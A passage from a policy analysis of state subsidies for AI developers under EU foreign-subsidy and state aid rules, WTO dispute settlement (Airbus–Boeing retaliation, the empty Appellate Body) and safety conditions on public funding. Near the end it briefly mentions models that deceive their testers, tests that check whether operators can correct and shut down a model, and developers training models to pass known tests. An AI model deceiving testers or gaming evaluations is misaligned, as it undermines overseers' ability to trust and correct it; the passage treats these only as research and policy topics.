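The JD.com decision could also matter for AI, because the Commission objected to subsidised capabilities as well as subsidised money. It found that Chinese support had helped build the logistics and technology that JD.com would provide to Ceconomy. Under the settlement, JD.com must deal with Ceconomy on market terms and offer other retailers the same logistics and technology services on the same terms (The Brussels Times, *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*, 2026). The commitments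 last ten years, and an independent trustee monitors them. An AI developer that buys a company could similarly have to offer its subsidised model to that company's competitors.

### The national champion buys a firm or bids for a contract

Suppose the government behind the sample package is outside the EU, and its national champion wants to buy a German cloud company with €600 million of EU turnover. The champion has to notify the Commission of the deal, because the package alone comes to €4 billion of financial contributions. The Commission would probably look hardest at the government's €1 billion purchase of the champion's shares, because the government overpaid by €200 million and the champion could spend the cash on the takeover.

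If the target were instead a French model developer with €80 million of revenue, the champion wouldn't have to file. AI firms are often worth a lot before they sell much. The American chip designer AMD agreed in 2024 to pay about $665 million for Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory of some 300 people. The Commission could still require a filing for such a deal, but it would have to hear of the deal in time and suspect a subsidy. More deals may escape the automatic filing requirement, because the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the findings of the first review* includes a higher turnover threshold for mergers among the changes the Commission is considering for 2027.

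Suppose that several EU health ministries jointly seek AI services worth €260 million. The champion bids €180 million, and its nearest rivals bid €240 million and €250 million. The champion would have to file, and the Commission would ask whether free computing time made the low bid possible. The champion might show that its newer model costs less to run. If it could not, it would have to offer commitments or risk a ban on the award. Most AI contracts are much smaller, so the filing rule will not cover them. The rule also works imperfectly for large procurements. The share with at least one filing or declaration rose from 40% to 70% in the first two years and then fell to 45% in late 2025.

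If the champion only sells subscriptions to European customers, the Commission would have to open a case itself. These cases are slow. The Commission inspected Nuctech's offices in April 2024 and opened an in-depth investigation twenty months later.

### Complaints from China and the United States

China's commerce ministry concluded in January 2025 that the EU's use of the regulation was a barrier to trade and investment. In 2026 China began ordering people not to comply, for Nuctech in May and for JD.com in August. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports the ministry's complaint that the Commission had demanded extensive information from Chinese banks, some of it unrelated to the case.

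The order did not stop the JD.com deal. *JD.com offers remedies in EU subsidy probe of Ceconomy deal* (Crofts and Hirst, 2026) reported that week that the company was proposing changes to satisfy the Commission. JD.com wanted the takeover, so it had a reason to settle. A Chinese developer that already sells in Europe and wants nothing from the Commission might prefer to obey Beijing. The Commission could then decide on the facts available, as officials do in countervailing duty cases, but its decision would rest on weaker evidence.

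American complaints are mostly about paperwork. USTR has listed the regulation among foreign trade barriers, and companies dislike having to trace ordinary government contracts across many countries. The law firm A&O Shearman also calls the burden disproportionate in *Marking its own homework, or a genuine attempt to reform?*. These complaints have some merit, since only three of 273 merger filings led to an in-depth investigation. The Chinese complaint about unequal treatment is weaker, because the EU also controls its own members' subsidies, in some respects more strictly.

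### State aid and the market investor test

The EU treaty prohibits state aid unless an exception applies. A measure counts as aid if it uses state resources, is attributable to the state, gives selected firms an advantage, and could distort competition and trade between member states. A government must notify the Commission of new aid and may not pay it until the Commission approves. If it pays anyway, competitors can go to a national court, and the Commission can order the government to recover incompatible aid from the past ten years, with interest. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld an order for Ireland to recover €13 billion from Apple.

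A government can avoid all this by acting as a private investor would. The simplest way to show this is to invest at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who contribute a meaningful share. The Commission accepted a private share of one third in a case about an Amsterdam fibre network, but rejected a share of 10% in a case about a Greek bank.

The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the round with €1.3 billion, and the French public investment bank Bpifrance took part alongside several private funds. If Bpifrance paid the same price as the private investors for the same rights, it gave no aid and had nothing to notify. A government would have much more trouble showing that it gave no aid if private investors had turned the developer down, which is when it is most likely to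 want to step in.

### What a member state may give for research

The main exception for research normally limits aid to 50% of a project's cost for industrial research, which seeks new knowledge, and 25% for experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into a product. Small firms and joint projects can get more. Under exemption rules that run to the end of 2026, governments can give up to €35 million per firm and project for industrial research, or €25 million for experimental development, without individual approval.

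If an EU member state gave the sample champion its €500 million of free computing time, approval would depend on what the champion used it for. If the champion developed a model at a total cost of €1.2 billion, the free time would cover about 42% of that. This is within the limit for industrial research but well over the limit for experimental development, which would be €300 million. Training a new version of a commercial model looks more like development, so the government would probably have to cut the free time.

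Buying the shares at €80 instead of €100, together with private investors, would remove the aid from the purchase. The ministries could keep their contract if they awarded it through a competitive tender. The Commission could not approve the chip bonus if it required chips from one member state, because that condition would break the EU's rules on free movement of goods.

Governments can exceed the research limits through an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), a joint scheme that normally needs at least four member states and must benefit the wider EU. The aid can cover the whole funding gap, the amount by which a project falls short of being profitable, and can extend to the first industrial use of the results. The Commission approved IPCEI aid of up to €8.1 billion for microelectronics in June 2023 and €1.2 billion for cloud and edge computing that December. The process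 is slow, and a frontier model could be out of date before the participants agree on the application.

### Why the gigafactory money mostly falls outside

State aid law does not cover money that EU bodies award directly, if national authorities have no say over its use. The European Investment Bank's loan to Airbus falls outside it for this reason, although a WTO complainant could still treat the loan as EU support. The EU has designed its largest AI programme around the same principle.

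That programme is a tender for AI gigafactories, computing sites with the equivalent of at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, is running it. The public side commits to buy computing time for five years once a site works, but does not pay for construction. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) caps the EU's purchases at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires the participating countries to at least match them. Together they can cover 34% of that cost, about the share that launch aid contributed to the A380.

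| EU money per project | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, committed | €100 million | €200 million |
| Expansion, if the next EU budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The 17% limit often matters more than these sums. A large site with €4 billion of computing equipment could receive at most €680 million from the EU over both phases, and at most the same amount from national governments. Across all projects, the EU has committed €1 billion and expects to add €4 billion after 2027. With national money, the total could reach €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract €20 billion of private investment.

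The EU's half is outside state aid law because EuroHPC awards it. It is harder to argue that the national half is also outside, since it comes from national treasuries. Governments commit their money before they know who will bid, and EuroHPC JU says in its answers to bidders' questions that governments have no role in choosing the winners, so the choice cannot be attributed to them. That argument would be weaker if a government promised money only for a site entirely within its borders. Any national money above the EU's contribution has to follow state aid rules.

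*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) also let governments transfer leftover pandemic recovery money to EuroHPC, which manages it and pays it out. Such money normally counts as state resources when national governments distribute it themselves.

This argument has weak points. EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the award, and participating countries normally sit on it, so it matters whether they stay out of the decision. The tender also lists the sums under the heading "State aid budget available". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's promise of a "de-risking effect" for operators, which sounds like an advantage. The better defence is that the public buys something at a competitive price. Bidders must offer the discounts any large long-term customer would get, and price counts in the ranking. If the winning prices are close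 to commercial ones, the purchases give little or no advantage, whoever chose the winners.

Bidders must also comply with the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nscale is British, so the group would have to report any British government money Nscale has received. The duty also covers main suppliers, such as any that account for more than 20% of the bid's value. If a consortium bought that much from Intel, it would have to report the American government's $8.9 billion purchase of Intel shares.

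### Does Europe tie its own hands?

Critics object that European governments need permission to help their firms, while the US and Chinese governments can spend without it. A government that has to wait months for approval may lose an investment to a country that can sign a contract in weeks. The EU has partly accepted this objection. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it allowed emergency aid to firms hit by energy prices, and in 2023 it let governments match foreign subsidies for clean technology. Longer-lasting rules for clean industry, adopted in June 2025, run to 2030. The Commission has also approved large grants for chip factories that are the first of their kind in Europe, including the €5 billion for Dresden. But none of these rules covers AI models, so a developer still depends mainly on the research limits, an IPCEI or money from EU bodies.

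The case for control is that without it the richest members would outbid the others. By January 2023 the Commission had approved €672 billion under the emergency rules, 53% of it for Germany and 24% for France. Governments never paid out much of that, but the approvals show which countries could afford large subsidies. Matching foreign subsidies can also waste money. In January 2024 the Commission let Germany offer the Swedish battery maker Northvolt €902 million to build a factory there instead of in the United States. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden fourteen months later.

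The gigafactory tender suggests that state aid law is not Europe's main obstacle. The EU designed the programme to avoid lengthy approvals, yet Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived, and the deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December. In early November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. It explained in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit the money.

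Waiting for approval is a drawback in an industry that moves as fast as AI, and a quicker procedure for computing and model development would be reasonable. Removing state aid control altogether would mostly help Germany and France, while smaller countries would have to pay more or lose the sites. It also would not create the private demand that a gigafactory needs to fill the rest of its capacity.

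## Bringing a WTO case and enforcing the result

The European Commission can stop state aid before a government pays it, but the WTO acts only after another government complains.

### From complaint to retaliation

The complaining government first requests consultations, which are confidential talks with the subsidising government. If the talks fail, the complainant can request a panel after 60 days for an actionable subsidy, or 30 days for a prohibited one. WTO members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, set up the panel. The respondent can block the first request, as the United States did on 24 November 2026 when Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs. At the next meeting, members set up the panel unless all of them, including the complainant, oppose it. The same rule applies to adopting reports, which makes them binding, and to authorising retaliation.

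After the panel reports, either side can appeal on points of law. A government that loses over an actionable subsidy has six months to comply. If the complainant thinks the government has not complied, a compliance panel decides, and either side can appeal that decision. The complainant can then ask to retaliate, and if the other government disputes the amount, an arbitrator sets it.

The treaties are unclear on whether compliance review or retaliation comes first. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* calls for members to authorise retaliation within 30 days of a missed deadline, but allows a compliance panel 90 days. In both aircraft cases the two sides agreed to finish the compliance review first. In December 2011 the United States asked to retaliate over Airbus, according to *US can seek $7.5 billion in retaliation in Airbus dispute, says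 WTO* (Raja, 2019), and the arbitrator suspended work on that request until July 2018.

| Stage (actionable subsidy) | Treaty timetable | Airbus case | Boeing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to panel report | about 7 months | 5 years 9 months | 5 years 9 months |
| Panel report to appeal ruling | about 4 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| Time to comply | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Deadline to compliance panel's report | about 3 months | 4 years 10 months | 4 years 9 months |
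| That report to appeal ruling | about 4 months | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Appeal ruling to arbitrator's figure | 2 months | 1 year 5 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Total | a little over 2 years | 15 years | 15 years 3 months |

Panels face no penalty for missing their deadlines. The aircraft cases were unusually complex, but a simple case can also run late. In DS623, the dispute over American clean energy credits, the United States did not contest the violations, yet the panel's report came 22 months after China's complaint. The treaty timetable for a prohibited subsidy allows about five months.

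An AI developer that releases a new flagship model every four months would release five during a case as quick as DS623, six during the full treaty timetable for an actionable subsidy, and 45 during a case as slow as Airbus.

### What the loser has to do

When a panel tells a government to withdraw a prohibited subsidy, it also sets the deadline. A government that loses a case over an actionable subsidy may remove the harm instead of withdrawing the subsidy, but the SCM Agreement does not explain how. Jain (2014), in *Interpreting the 'Removal' Obligation in Article 7.8 of the WTO SCM Agreement*, suggests that equivalent subsidies, price controls or limits on quantities could all qualify, and argues that a measure should be judged by its result rather than its method.

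WTO remedies apply only going forward because, as Jain notes, interpreters of the SCM Agreement take "withdraw" to mean that the government stops granting the subsidy. Governments have a practical reason to like this rule, since nearly all of them subsidise something and could otherwise face claims for decades of past support. But under this rule, a government that loses a case gives up very little by delaying. Cherie Taylor, a law professor in Houston, argues that losing governments have used gaps in the procedure to put off compliance for long periods, sometimes permanently.

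Applied to the sample package, a ruling that became binding three years after the payments would have these effects:

- *Loan.* The government would have to charge a market rate from then on, but the firm would keep about €480 million of interest it had already saved.
- *Computing time.* The firm would have used it all, so there would be nothing left to correct.
- *Chip bonus.* If the government had paid the whole €200 million, dropping the condition would let the firm buy foreign chips from then on. The firm would have to repay the money only if a panel followed the Australian leather ruling.

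A government that expects to lose a WTO case therefore has a reason to pay the subsidy early and in one sum. The long-term loan is the easiest measure to correct, although it has the weakest link to an exported product.

### How the arbitrators reached $7.5 billion

For an actionable subsidy, retaliation has to be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects". The arbitrator in the Airbus case therefore valued the harm to Boeing rather than the loans to Airbus. The October 2020 arbitration decision in the Boeing case goes back through that calculation.

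The arbitrator started from the period the compliance panel had examined, December 2011 to the end of 2013. In those 25 months, Boeing had lost five orders to Airbus because of the subsidies. Airbus had sold 50 A350s to Cathay Pacific, Singapore Airlines and United, and 54 A380s to Emirates and the Russian airline Transaero. It had also delivered 47 A380s in six markets where the subsidies had impeded Boeing's sales.

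The arbitrator then matched each Airbus aircraft with its closest Boeing competitor, which for the A380 was the 747-8, and assumed that Boeing would have sold the same number. Prices came from similar orders that Boeing had actually won. Transaero's order counted for nothing, because the airline had gone bankrupt and cancelled it. The arbitrator added up the values in 2013 dollars, divided by the number of months and multiplied by 12:

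total value ÷ 25 × 12 = $7,496.623 million a year

This implies a total of about $15.6 billion. The figure covers the full price of the aircraft, not Boeing's lost profit.

The assumption that a 747 would have replaced each A380 looks generous to Boeing. Some airlines that bought the A380 might have chosen smaller aircraft instead, or bought nothing. But the compliance panel had found only that Boeing's deliveries would have been "higher" without the subsidies, and the arbitrator had to turn that into a number. *A $7.5 Billion Ammunition from the WTO?* (2019) quotes the arbitrator calling one-for-one replacement "reasonable" on the evidence.

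The ceiling also has no end date. If the United States had used it in full for five years, it could have restricted $37.5 billion of trade in response to $15.6 billion of lost business. That is hard to defend as compensation but easier to defend as pressure, since the EU could end the retaliation by complying. The EU asked the arbitrator to wait for a ruling on its 2018 claim that it had complied, but the arbitrator went ahead (近藤 2020, *EC 及びその一部加盟国－大型民間航空機の貿易に関する措置*).

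### How the EU got $4 billion

In the Boeing case the two sides were much further apart. During the arbitration the EU claimed $8.58 billion a year, and the United States initially said the figure could not exceed $411.8 million.

The arbitrator counted three single-aisle orders that Airbus had lost because of Washington State's tax break, from Air Canada, Icelandair and Fly Dubai. It also counted a threat to Airbus deliveries in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which came from earlier orders by Delta and Fly Dubai. This time the arbitrator took prices from Airbus's final offers and made a deduction for orders that airlines had cancelled or might cancel. The United States also wanted a discount for the chance that Airbus would have lost the sales anyway, but the published formula for the threatened deliveries contains none. The arbitrator arrived at $3,993,212,564 a year.

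The EU had also asked the arbitrator to count four orders that Airbus lost to the 787 in 2005 because of NASA and Pentagon research money. The arbitrator refused because the Appellate Body had been unable to establish whether the effects of that money continued after the 2012 deadline, which left only the harm from the tax break to value. The EU had won on research in the original case but received no right to retaliate for it. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to challenge AI support, most of which resembles the research money more than the tax break.

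The arbitrator did not take Washington State's repeal of the tax break into account. USTR argued that the repeal left the EU with "no lawful basis" for tariffs.

By the same method, the Canadian company's loss of a €50 million server contract in Brazil would let Canada retaliate against only €25 million of trade a year, assuming a two-year reference period. A 25% tariff on that trade would raise about €6 million. A lost data-centre order worth €3 billion would allow retaliation against €1.5 billion of trade a year. A government should therefore build its complaint around a few very large, well-documented orders.

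The treaty requires only that retaliation against a prohibited subsidy be "appropriate", and arbitrators have based the amount on the size of the subsidy instead of the harm it caused. In 2002 an arbitrator let the EU retaliate by up to $4.043 billion a year over the American tax break for exporters, which was roughly what the tax break cost the US treasury. By that measure, a chip bonus of €200 million a year would justify about the same amount of retaliation each year, even if no foreign chipmaker could prove a lost sale.

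Retaliation can also extend beyond goods. A government should first target the sector where the violation occurred. It can retaliate under another treaty if this would not be practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough. According to Baker McKenzie, the American authorisation covered goods and services. The EU's award also lets it suspend services commitments, so in principle it could restrict American cloud or AI services in response to a tax break for Boeing.

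### The empty Appellate Body

Enforcement depends on a ruling becoming binding. A losing government can now prevent that by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, because WTO members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Naidu notes that the United States faces no pressure to comply with the DS623 report, which it appealed in February 2026.

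Filling the Appellate Body's seats requires consensus, and the United States refuses to agree. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to start filling them. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States blocked the proposal, saying that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to and citing 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

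Some American complaints about the Appellate Body are fair. Under the treaty, an appeal may "in no case" exceed 90 days, but the two compliance appeals over aircraft took 19 and 21 months. By blocking every appointment, however, the United States has also given each losing government a veto over rulings, which the treaty was meant to abolish. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would remove the veto without restoring the Appellate Body. Any such change would need American consent.

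A panel report can still be useful in negotiations. In July 2026, a panel reported on Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric cars. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked WTO members to delay adopting the report, most recently until 17 December, while the two governments look for a settlement.

### The interim arrangement and the EU's own law

In 2020 a group of governments set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants promise to send appeals between them to arbitration, which the dispute rules already allow, and to accept the award as final. The arbitrators come from a standing pool of ten. According to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), Cambodia's entry in September brought the arrangement to 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade.

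The EU, China, Japan, Britain and Canada belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, but the United States does not. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a March statement by the participants' ministers, does not list South Korea, India or the United Arab Emirates as participants either. All four countries back AI heavily, so the arrangement leaves out much of the support that a complainant might want to challenge.

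The arrangement has been little used, with awards in 2022 and 2025. That may be a good sign, because governments have less reason to appeal just for delay when they know the appeal will be heard. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years and hope that the arrangement will eventually cover all WTO members.

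The EU has a second option against governments outside the arrangement. Since February 2021, its trade enforcement regulation has let it retaliate after winning before a panel if the other side refuses arbitration and appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The retaliation can cover goods, services and some intellectual property rights. In 2023 the Commission consulted companies about using the regulation against Indonesia, which had appealed a ruling on its nickel ore exports.

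The law's legal basis is questionable because WTO rules require members to authorise retaliation. The EU's best argument is that a government that blocks the procedure cannot complain when the other side retaliates without authorisation. But the EU is badly placed to argue this, because it has itself blocked rulings on Airbus and Indonesian steel by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. No arbitrator would set the amount of retaliation, so the target could dispute that as well as the right to retaliate.

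### What governments do not disclose

Under Article 7 of the SCM Agreement, a complainant's request for consultations, the first step in a case, must include the available evidence of the subsidy and the harm. Omissions from that request can cause problems later. When the EU first complained about Boeing in October 2004, the United States objected that 13 of the 28 programmes in the EU's request for a panel had not appeared in its request for consultations. The EU disagreed but filed again the following June.

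The reports that governments owe the WTO should supply much of this evidence. Article 25 requires the reports to cover every specific subsidy and to give its form, amount, purpose and duration, along with data on its trade effects. According to the WTO, 93 members still had not filed their 2025 reports on 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Some governments lack staff for the work, but only nine of the 33 members invited to the next round of technical help had said they would take part.

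A government that does not report its subsidies to the WTO faces no penalty. Other members can only ask for details in writing and raise the matter in the subsidies committee. Reporting subsidies is not an admission of a violation, but it gives rivals a list of programmes to investigate.

The contents of the filed reports probably matter more for AI than the number missing. China, the EU, Japan and South Korea have all submitted 2025 reports, but Article 25 requires a programme's total or yearly budget, not the terms of each deal. A government could report lending €2 billion to AI developers without disclosing the interest rate, the repayment terms or the borrowers' names. A complainant needs the rate to prove a benefit, and usually needs the borrower's records to prove harm.

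The SCM Agreement has a procedure for collecting such information from both governments, and the Appellate Body held in 2012 that a respondent cannot block it. A panel may also draw unfavourable conclusions from a refusal to answer. But the procedure starts only once a panel exists, so the complainant still has to find the subsidy on its own, which may be the hardest step when the subsidy is an unpublished discount on electricity.

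### What a winning AI complaint would yield

The value of a victory depends mostly on which governments are involved.

| Complaint | If the loser appeals | What the winner can do |
|---|---|---|
| US against China, or China against the US | The report never becomes binding | Act under its own laws, without WTO approval |
| EU against the US | The report never becomes binding | Retaliate under the EU's 2021 law |
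| US against the EU | The report never becomes binding, unless the EU agrees to arbitration | Act under American tariff laws |
| EU against China, or China against the EU | Arbitrators decide, and the award is binding | Retaliate with WTO approval if the loser does not comply |

*US–China.* Each government has already lost a case to the other and blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. China did this in 2023 over its tariffs on American goods, and the United States did it over its clean energy credits. If the United States won a case against China's discounted electricity for users of Chinese chips, the public finding that the discount is illegal might help persuade other governments to investigate. But the ruling would give Washington no power that it doesn't already claim under its own tariff laws. China would gain about as little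 from winning a case against American chip subsidies.

*US–EU.* A European victory would be worth somewhat more, because EU law would let the Commission respond to a blocked panel report with tariffs or limits on American digital services. The Commission would have to weigh that against the likely American response, and it has kept much larger retaliation suspended in the wider tariff dispute. Realistically, the EU would gain a better position in negotiations. An American victory would have much the same effect for the United States.

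Of the disputes considered here, only one between the EU and China could be expected to end in a binding ruling and, if necessary, authorised retaliation. The panel stage alone will take well over two years in China's case against the EU's electric car duties, so a similar AI case would take more than three years with an appeal and time to comply. The best target would be a published scheme that requires domestic chips and will run for many years, because the complainant would not have to prove harm and the government would still have payments to stop after a ruling. A ruling against a single grant for training a model would come after the firm had spent the money.

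## Attaching safety conditions to public money

The sample package pays out only if independent testers examine each new model before its release. Governments like such conditions because a developer that would fight a new law may accept the same duty in exchange for money. But the conditions do very little to protect the funding against a trade complaint, and a badly written condition can make the complaint easier to win.

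### What governments could ask for and what they ask for now

Safety-conditioned support could require any of the following:

- *Testing before release.* Outside experts check, for example, whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or whether its operators can reliably correct it and shut it down.
- *Security of model weights.* A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, has published five levels of protection, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states.
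- *Incident reporting.* The developer tells a public agency about thefts, serious misuse and failures of control within a set number of days.
- *Computing time for safety research.* The developer reserves a fixed share of its machines for this work.

The last condition is the hardest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team ten months later, and one of the team's leaders said they had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A firm can also meet the condition without doing any more safety work. Suppose a developer already uses 10% of its computing power for safety research, and the state gives it an equal amount reserved for safety. The developer can move its own machines to training the next model, leaving the total used for safety unchanged. The contract therefore needs a baseline, such as last year's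 safety computing, and usage logs that an auditor can read.

Several large schemes pay for computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing's city government allocates 100 million yuan a year to firms that run large-scale model services, and that Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half of a firm's computing costs. In that paper's model, such subsidies help consumers, but the gain exceeds the public cost only if the firms' costs are below a certain level. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) also cites the EU's AI Factories, which give access to supercomputers, and a 2024 Japanese programme that paid for more computing capacity.

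Explicit links between public AI money and safety seem to be rare and small. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The project funds safety research but places no conditions on developers that receive public support for other purposes. A 2025 California law includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to advance safe and fair AI, but leaves the details to a consortium. The US federal government has set a funding condition that could instead discourage states from regulating AI. Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, agencies are to limit a state's AI funding if the state's AI rules might make that funding less effective.

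Governments already attach policy conditions to industrial support. The 2022 American chip law bars grant recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years, and officials asked firms seeking more than $150 million to submit a childcare plan. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that even universities and nonprofits should remain under oversight when they get subsidised computing, because poorly supervised science funding has paid for needlessly risky research. The case for oversight is stronger for a subsidised company that trains frontier models.

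### Does the cost of compliance reduce the subsidy?

A developer that receives a €100 million grant and has to spend €10 million on tests is arguably only €90 million better off. The SCM Agreement's rules on benefit do not mention compliance costs, so whether the €10 million is deducted depends on the law of the country that imposes the countervailing duty. American law lets officials subtract an application fee or a similar payment made to qualify, and little else. EU law is worded more broadly and allows a deduction for costs that a firm necessarily incurred to get the subsidy, but the European Commission's guidelines normally accept only compulsory payments to the government, which excludes fees to private laboratories.

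The economic case for a deduction is also weaker than it looks. Leading developers already test their models, and some of the tests make the product easier to sell. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A subsidy condition that only repeats these duties adds no cost. Even if the sample firm spent an extra €20 million a year on testing and officials subtracted all of it, its first-year benefit of about €1.06 billion would fall by less than 2%.

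The government would do better to buy the safety work separately. If it pays a fair price of €30 million for tests and research and uses the results itself, it is buying services and gives the company no benefit. The rest of the package would still be a subsidy, but the €30 million would not count toward it.

### Safety tests and specificity

A scheme that pays automatically can avoid being classed as specific, but the WTO treaty text requires its criteria to be "economic in nature and horizontal in application". A safety test can apply in every industry, though it is harder to call economic. No ruling settles whether it qualifies. A government could argue that the phrase is meant to exclude political favouritism, and that a test measuring the risk of costly accidents is economic enough.

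The drafter can improve the odds by basing the payment on money spent. A rule that the state refunds half of what any firm spends on accredited safety testing is much closer to an economic criterion than a rule that the state pays firms whose models are safe. The refund rule also removes most of the officials' discretion.

Trade law favours a fixed, published pass mark because eligibility has to be automatic. But developers who know exactly what a test contains can train a model to pass it, so safety testers want to change the questions and use their judgement. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure, the accreditation rules and the reasons for each decision, but keep the test questions secret.

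A scheme that fails the footnote's test may still pass if enough different firms use it in practice. But few companies train frontier models, so a refund for testing them would go to a handful of firms however it was worded. A refund that also covered AI in medical devices, cars and banking would have a better chance of passing, but most of its budget would go to firms that pose little of the risk the government is worried about.

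### How a condition can change the harm

Safety conditions may help a subsidizing government most when a complainant tries to prove harm. NASA's research money hurt Airbus by giving Boeing a head start with technology Airbus did not have. If a developer has to publish its safety research, rivals can use the results too, so the research gives the developer much less of an advantage.

Required tests also take time, which can reduce the head start a subsidy gives a firm. If free computing time brings a model forward by six months and the tests take two, the head start is four months, and the government has dated test reports to prove it. But if the firm would have spent the same two months on testing without the subsidy, the head start is still six months.

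### Conditions that create a new breach

Each safety condition has a neutral version and a version that gives foreign governments something to attack.

| Aim | Neutral version | Risky version | Why it is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Any accredited laboratory, foreign ones included | Only domestic laboratories | May breach the duty in the GATS to treat foreign suppliers equally |
| Weight security | Any hardware that meets a published standard | "Trusted" chips, meaning domestic ones | Banned domestic-goods condition |
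| Incident reports | The same report from every recipient | Foreign-owned firms must also hand over model designs | May breach the same GATS duty |
| Safety computing | A share of computing on any machines | A share of computing on domestic machines | Banned domestic-goods condition |
| Certification | The same payment wherever the product sells | More money when certified servers sell abroad | Banned export condition |

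The ban on subsidies conditioned on using domestic goods does not cover a requirement to use a domestic testing laboratory, because testing is a service. To challenge that requirement, a foreign laboratory's government would have to rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) and show that the subsidising country had opened its market for technical testing.

Testing whether a model can help design a weapon can reveal dangerous information, so a government may have good reasons to keep some tests within the country. It could require security clearance for the staff and allow cleared foreign laboratories to take part. It may also require the developer to keep the weights in a domestic data centre, because the 777X ruling allows conditions on where a firm works.

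### The list of permitted subsidies that lapsed

Between 1995 and the end of 1999, Article 8 of the SCM Agreement shielded certain specific subsidies from WTO complaints and countervailing duties. The article covered research, aid to poor regions and environmental upgrades.

A government could pay up to 75% of the cost of industrial research, which the treaty defines as a planned search for new knowledge that may lead to better products. The limit was 50% for "pre-competitive development", which turns that knowledge into a design or a first prototype that nobody could use commercially. The money could cover research staff, equipment used only for the research, consultants, overheads and running costs. If a project included both kinds of work, the limit was the simple average of the two rates, 62.5%. A €40 million project could therefore receive up to €25 million, however it divided its budget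 between the two.

Environmental aid had a much lower limit of 20% of the cost of adapting existing facilities to new legal requirements. A government could pay only once, the facilities had to be at least two years old, and the aid had to be open to every firm that could adopt the new equipment.

To get this protection, a government had to notify the programme to the WTO before starting it. Other members could ask about individual grants, and disagreements could go to binding arbitration with a 120-day limit. Even a permitted programme could lead to retaliation if it caused serious, hard-to-repair damage to another country's industry.

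Article 31 limited the list to five years unless members agreed to extend it. It also ended a rule that presumed serious prejudice when subsidies exceeded 5% of a product's value, or when a government covered an industry's operating losses or forgave a firm's debt. The subsidising government could rebut the presumption by showing that none of the listed market effects had occurred. The sample servers, with a subsidy rate of 9% in a countervailing duty case, would probably have exceeded the 5% threshold. The expiry therefore made useful research aid easier to challenge and very large subsidies harder to challenge.

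Article 8 would not have protected the sample package. Free computing time covers the whole cost of the computing, well above the limits, and training a model for sale is commercial work, not research. Testing a finished product before release would not count as research either. Article 8 would have protected a programme of research on, for example, how to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, as long as the state paid no more than three quarters of the cost.

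### Proposals to revive it

The African Group, which represents African countries at the WTO, has made the most detailed proposal. Kanth reported in *WTO* (2023) that the group asked to restore Article 8 for developing countries, with higher limits for research and environmental upgrades. It argued that the public sector has to carry most research in these countries because private firms do so little. It also wanted developing countries to be allowed to require the use of domestic goods up to an agreed threshold, which in AI might let a government pay a developer to buy some of its servers locally. The group listed "digital industrialization" among the challenges that the rules should address.

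The group repeated its call to rebalance the rules in June 2024, according to Third World Network, and asked again for the old protections in October 2025. Naidu considers this the most precise proposal that developing countries have made on industrial subsidies. She also warns that it would give them less room than its supporters hope, because governments increasingly use state-directed channels, organised to fall outside WTO rules, to promote the industries these countries most need to enter.

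Matthes and Sultan (2023), of the German Economic Institute, advised the EU to accept more room for African subsidies in return for new rules against distorting subsidies by the largest economies. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating Subsidy Reform at the WTO* (2024) recommends WTO guidance on subsidies for global public goods. AI safety research arguably fits that description, because a method for controlling one model can often be used on others and a serious accident could cross borders.

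An AI version of Article 8 would need its own terms:

| Feature | Old Article 8 | Possible AI safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible work | Research, and development up to a non-commercial prototype | A published list of safety topics, updated often |
| Limit | 75% for research, 50% for development, 20% for environmental upgrades | 75% or more for published research, about 20% for testing a firm's own product |
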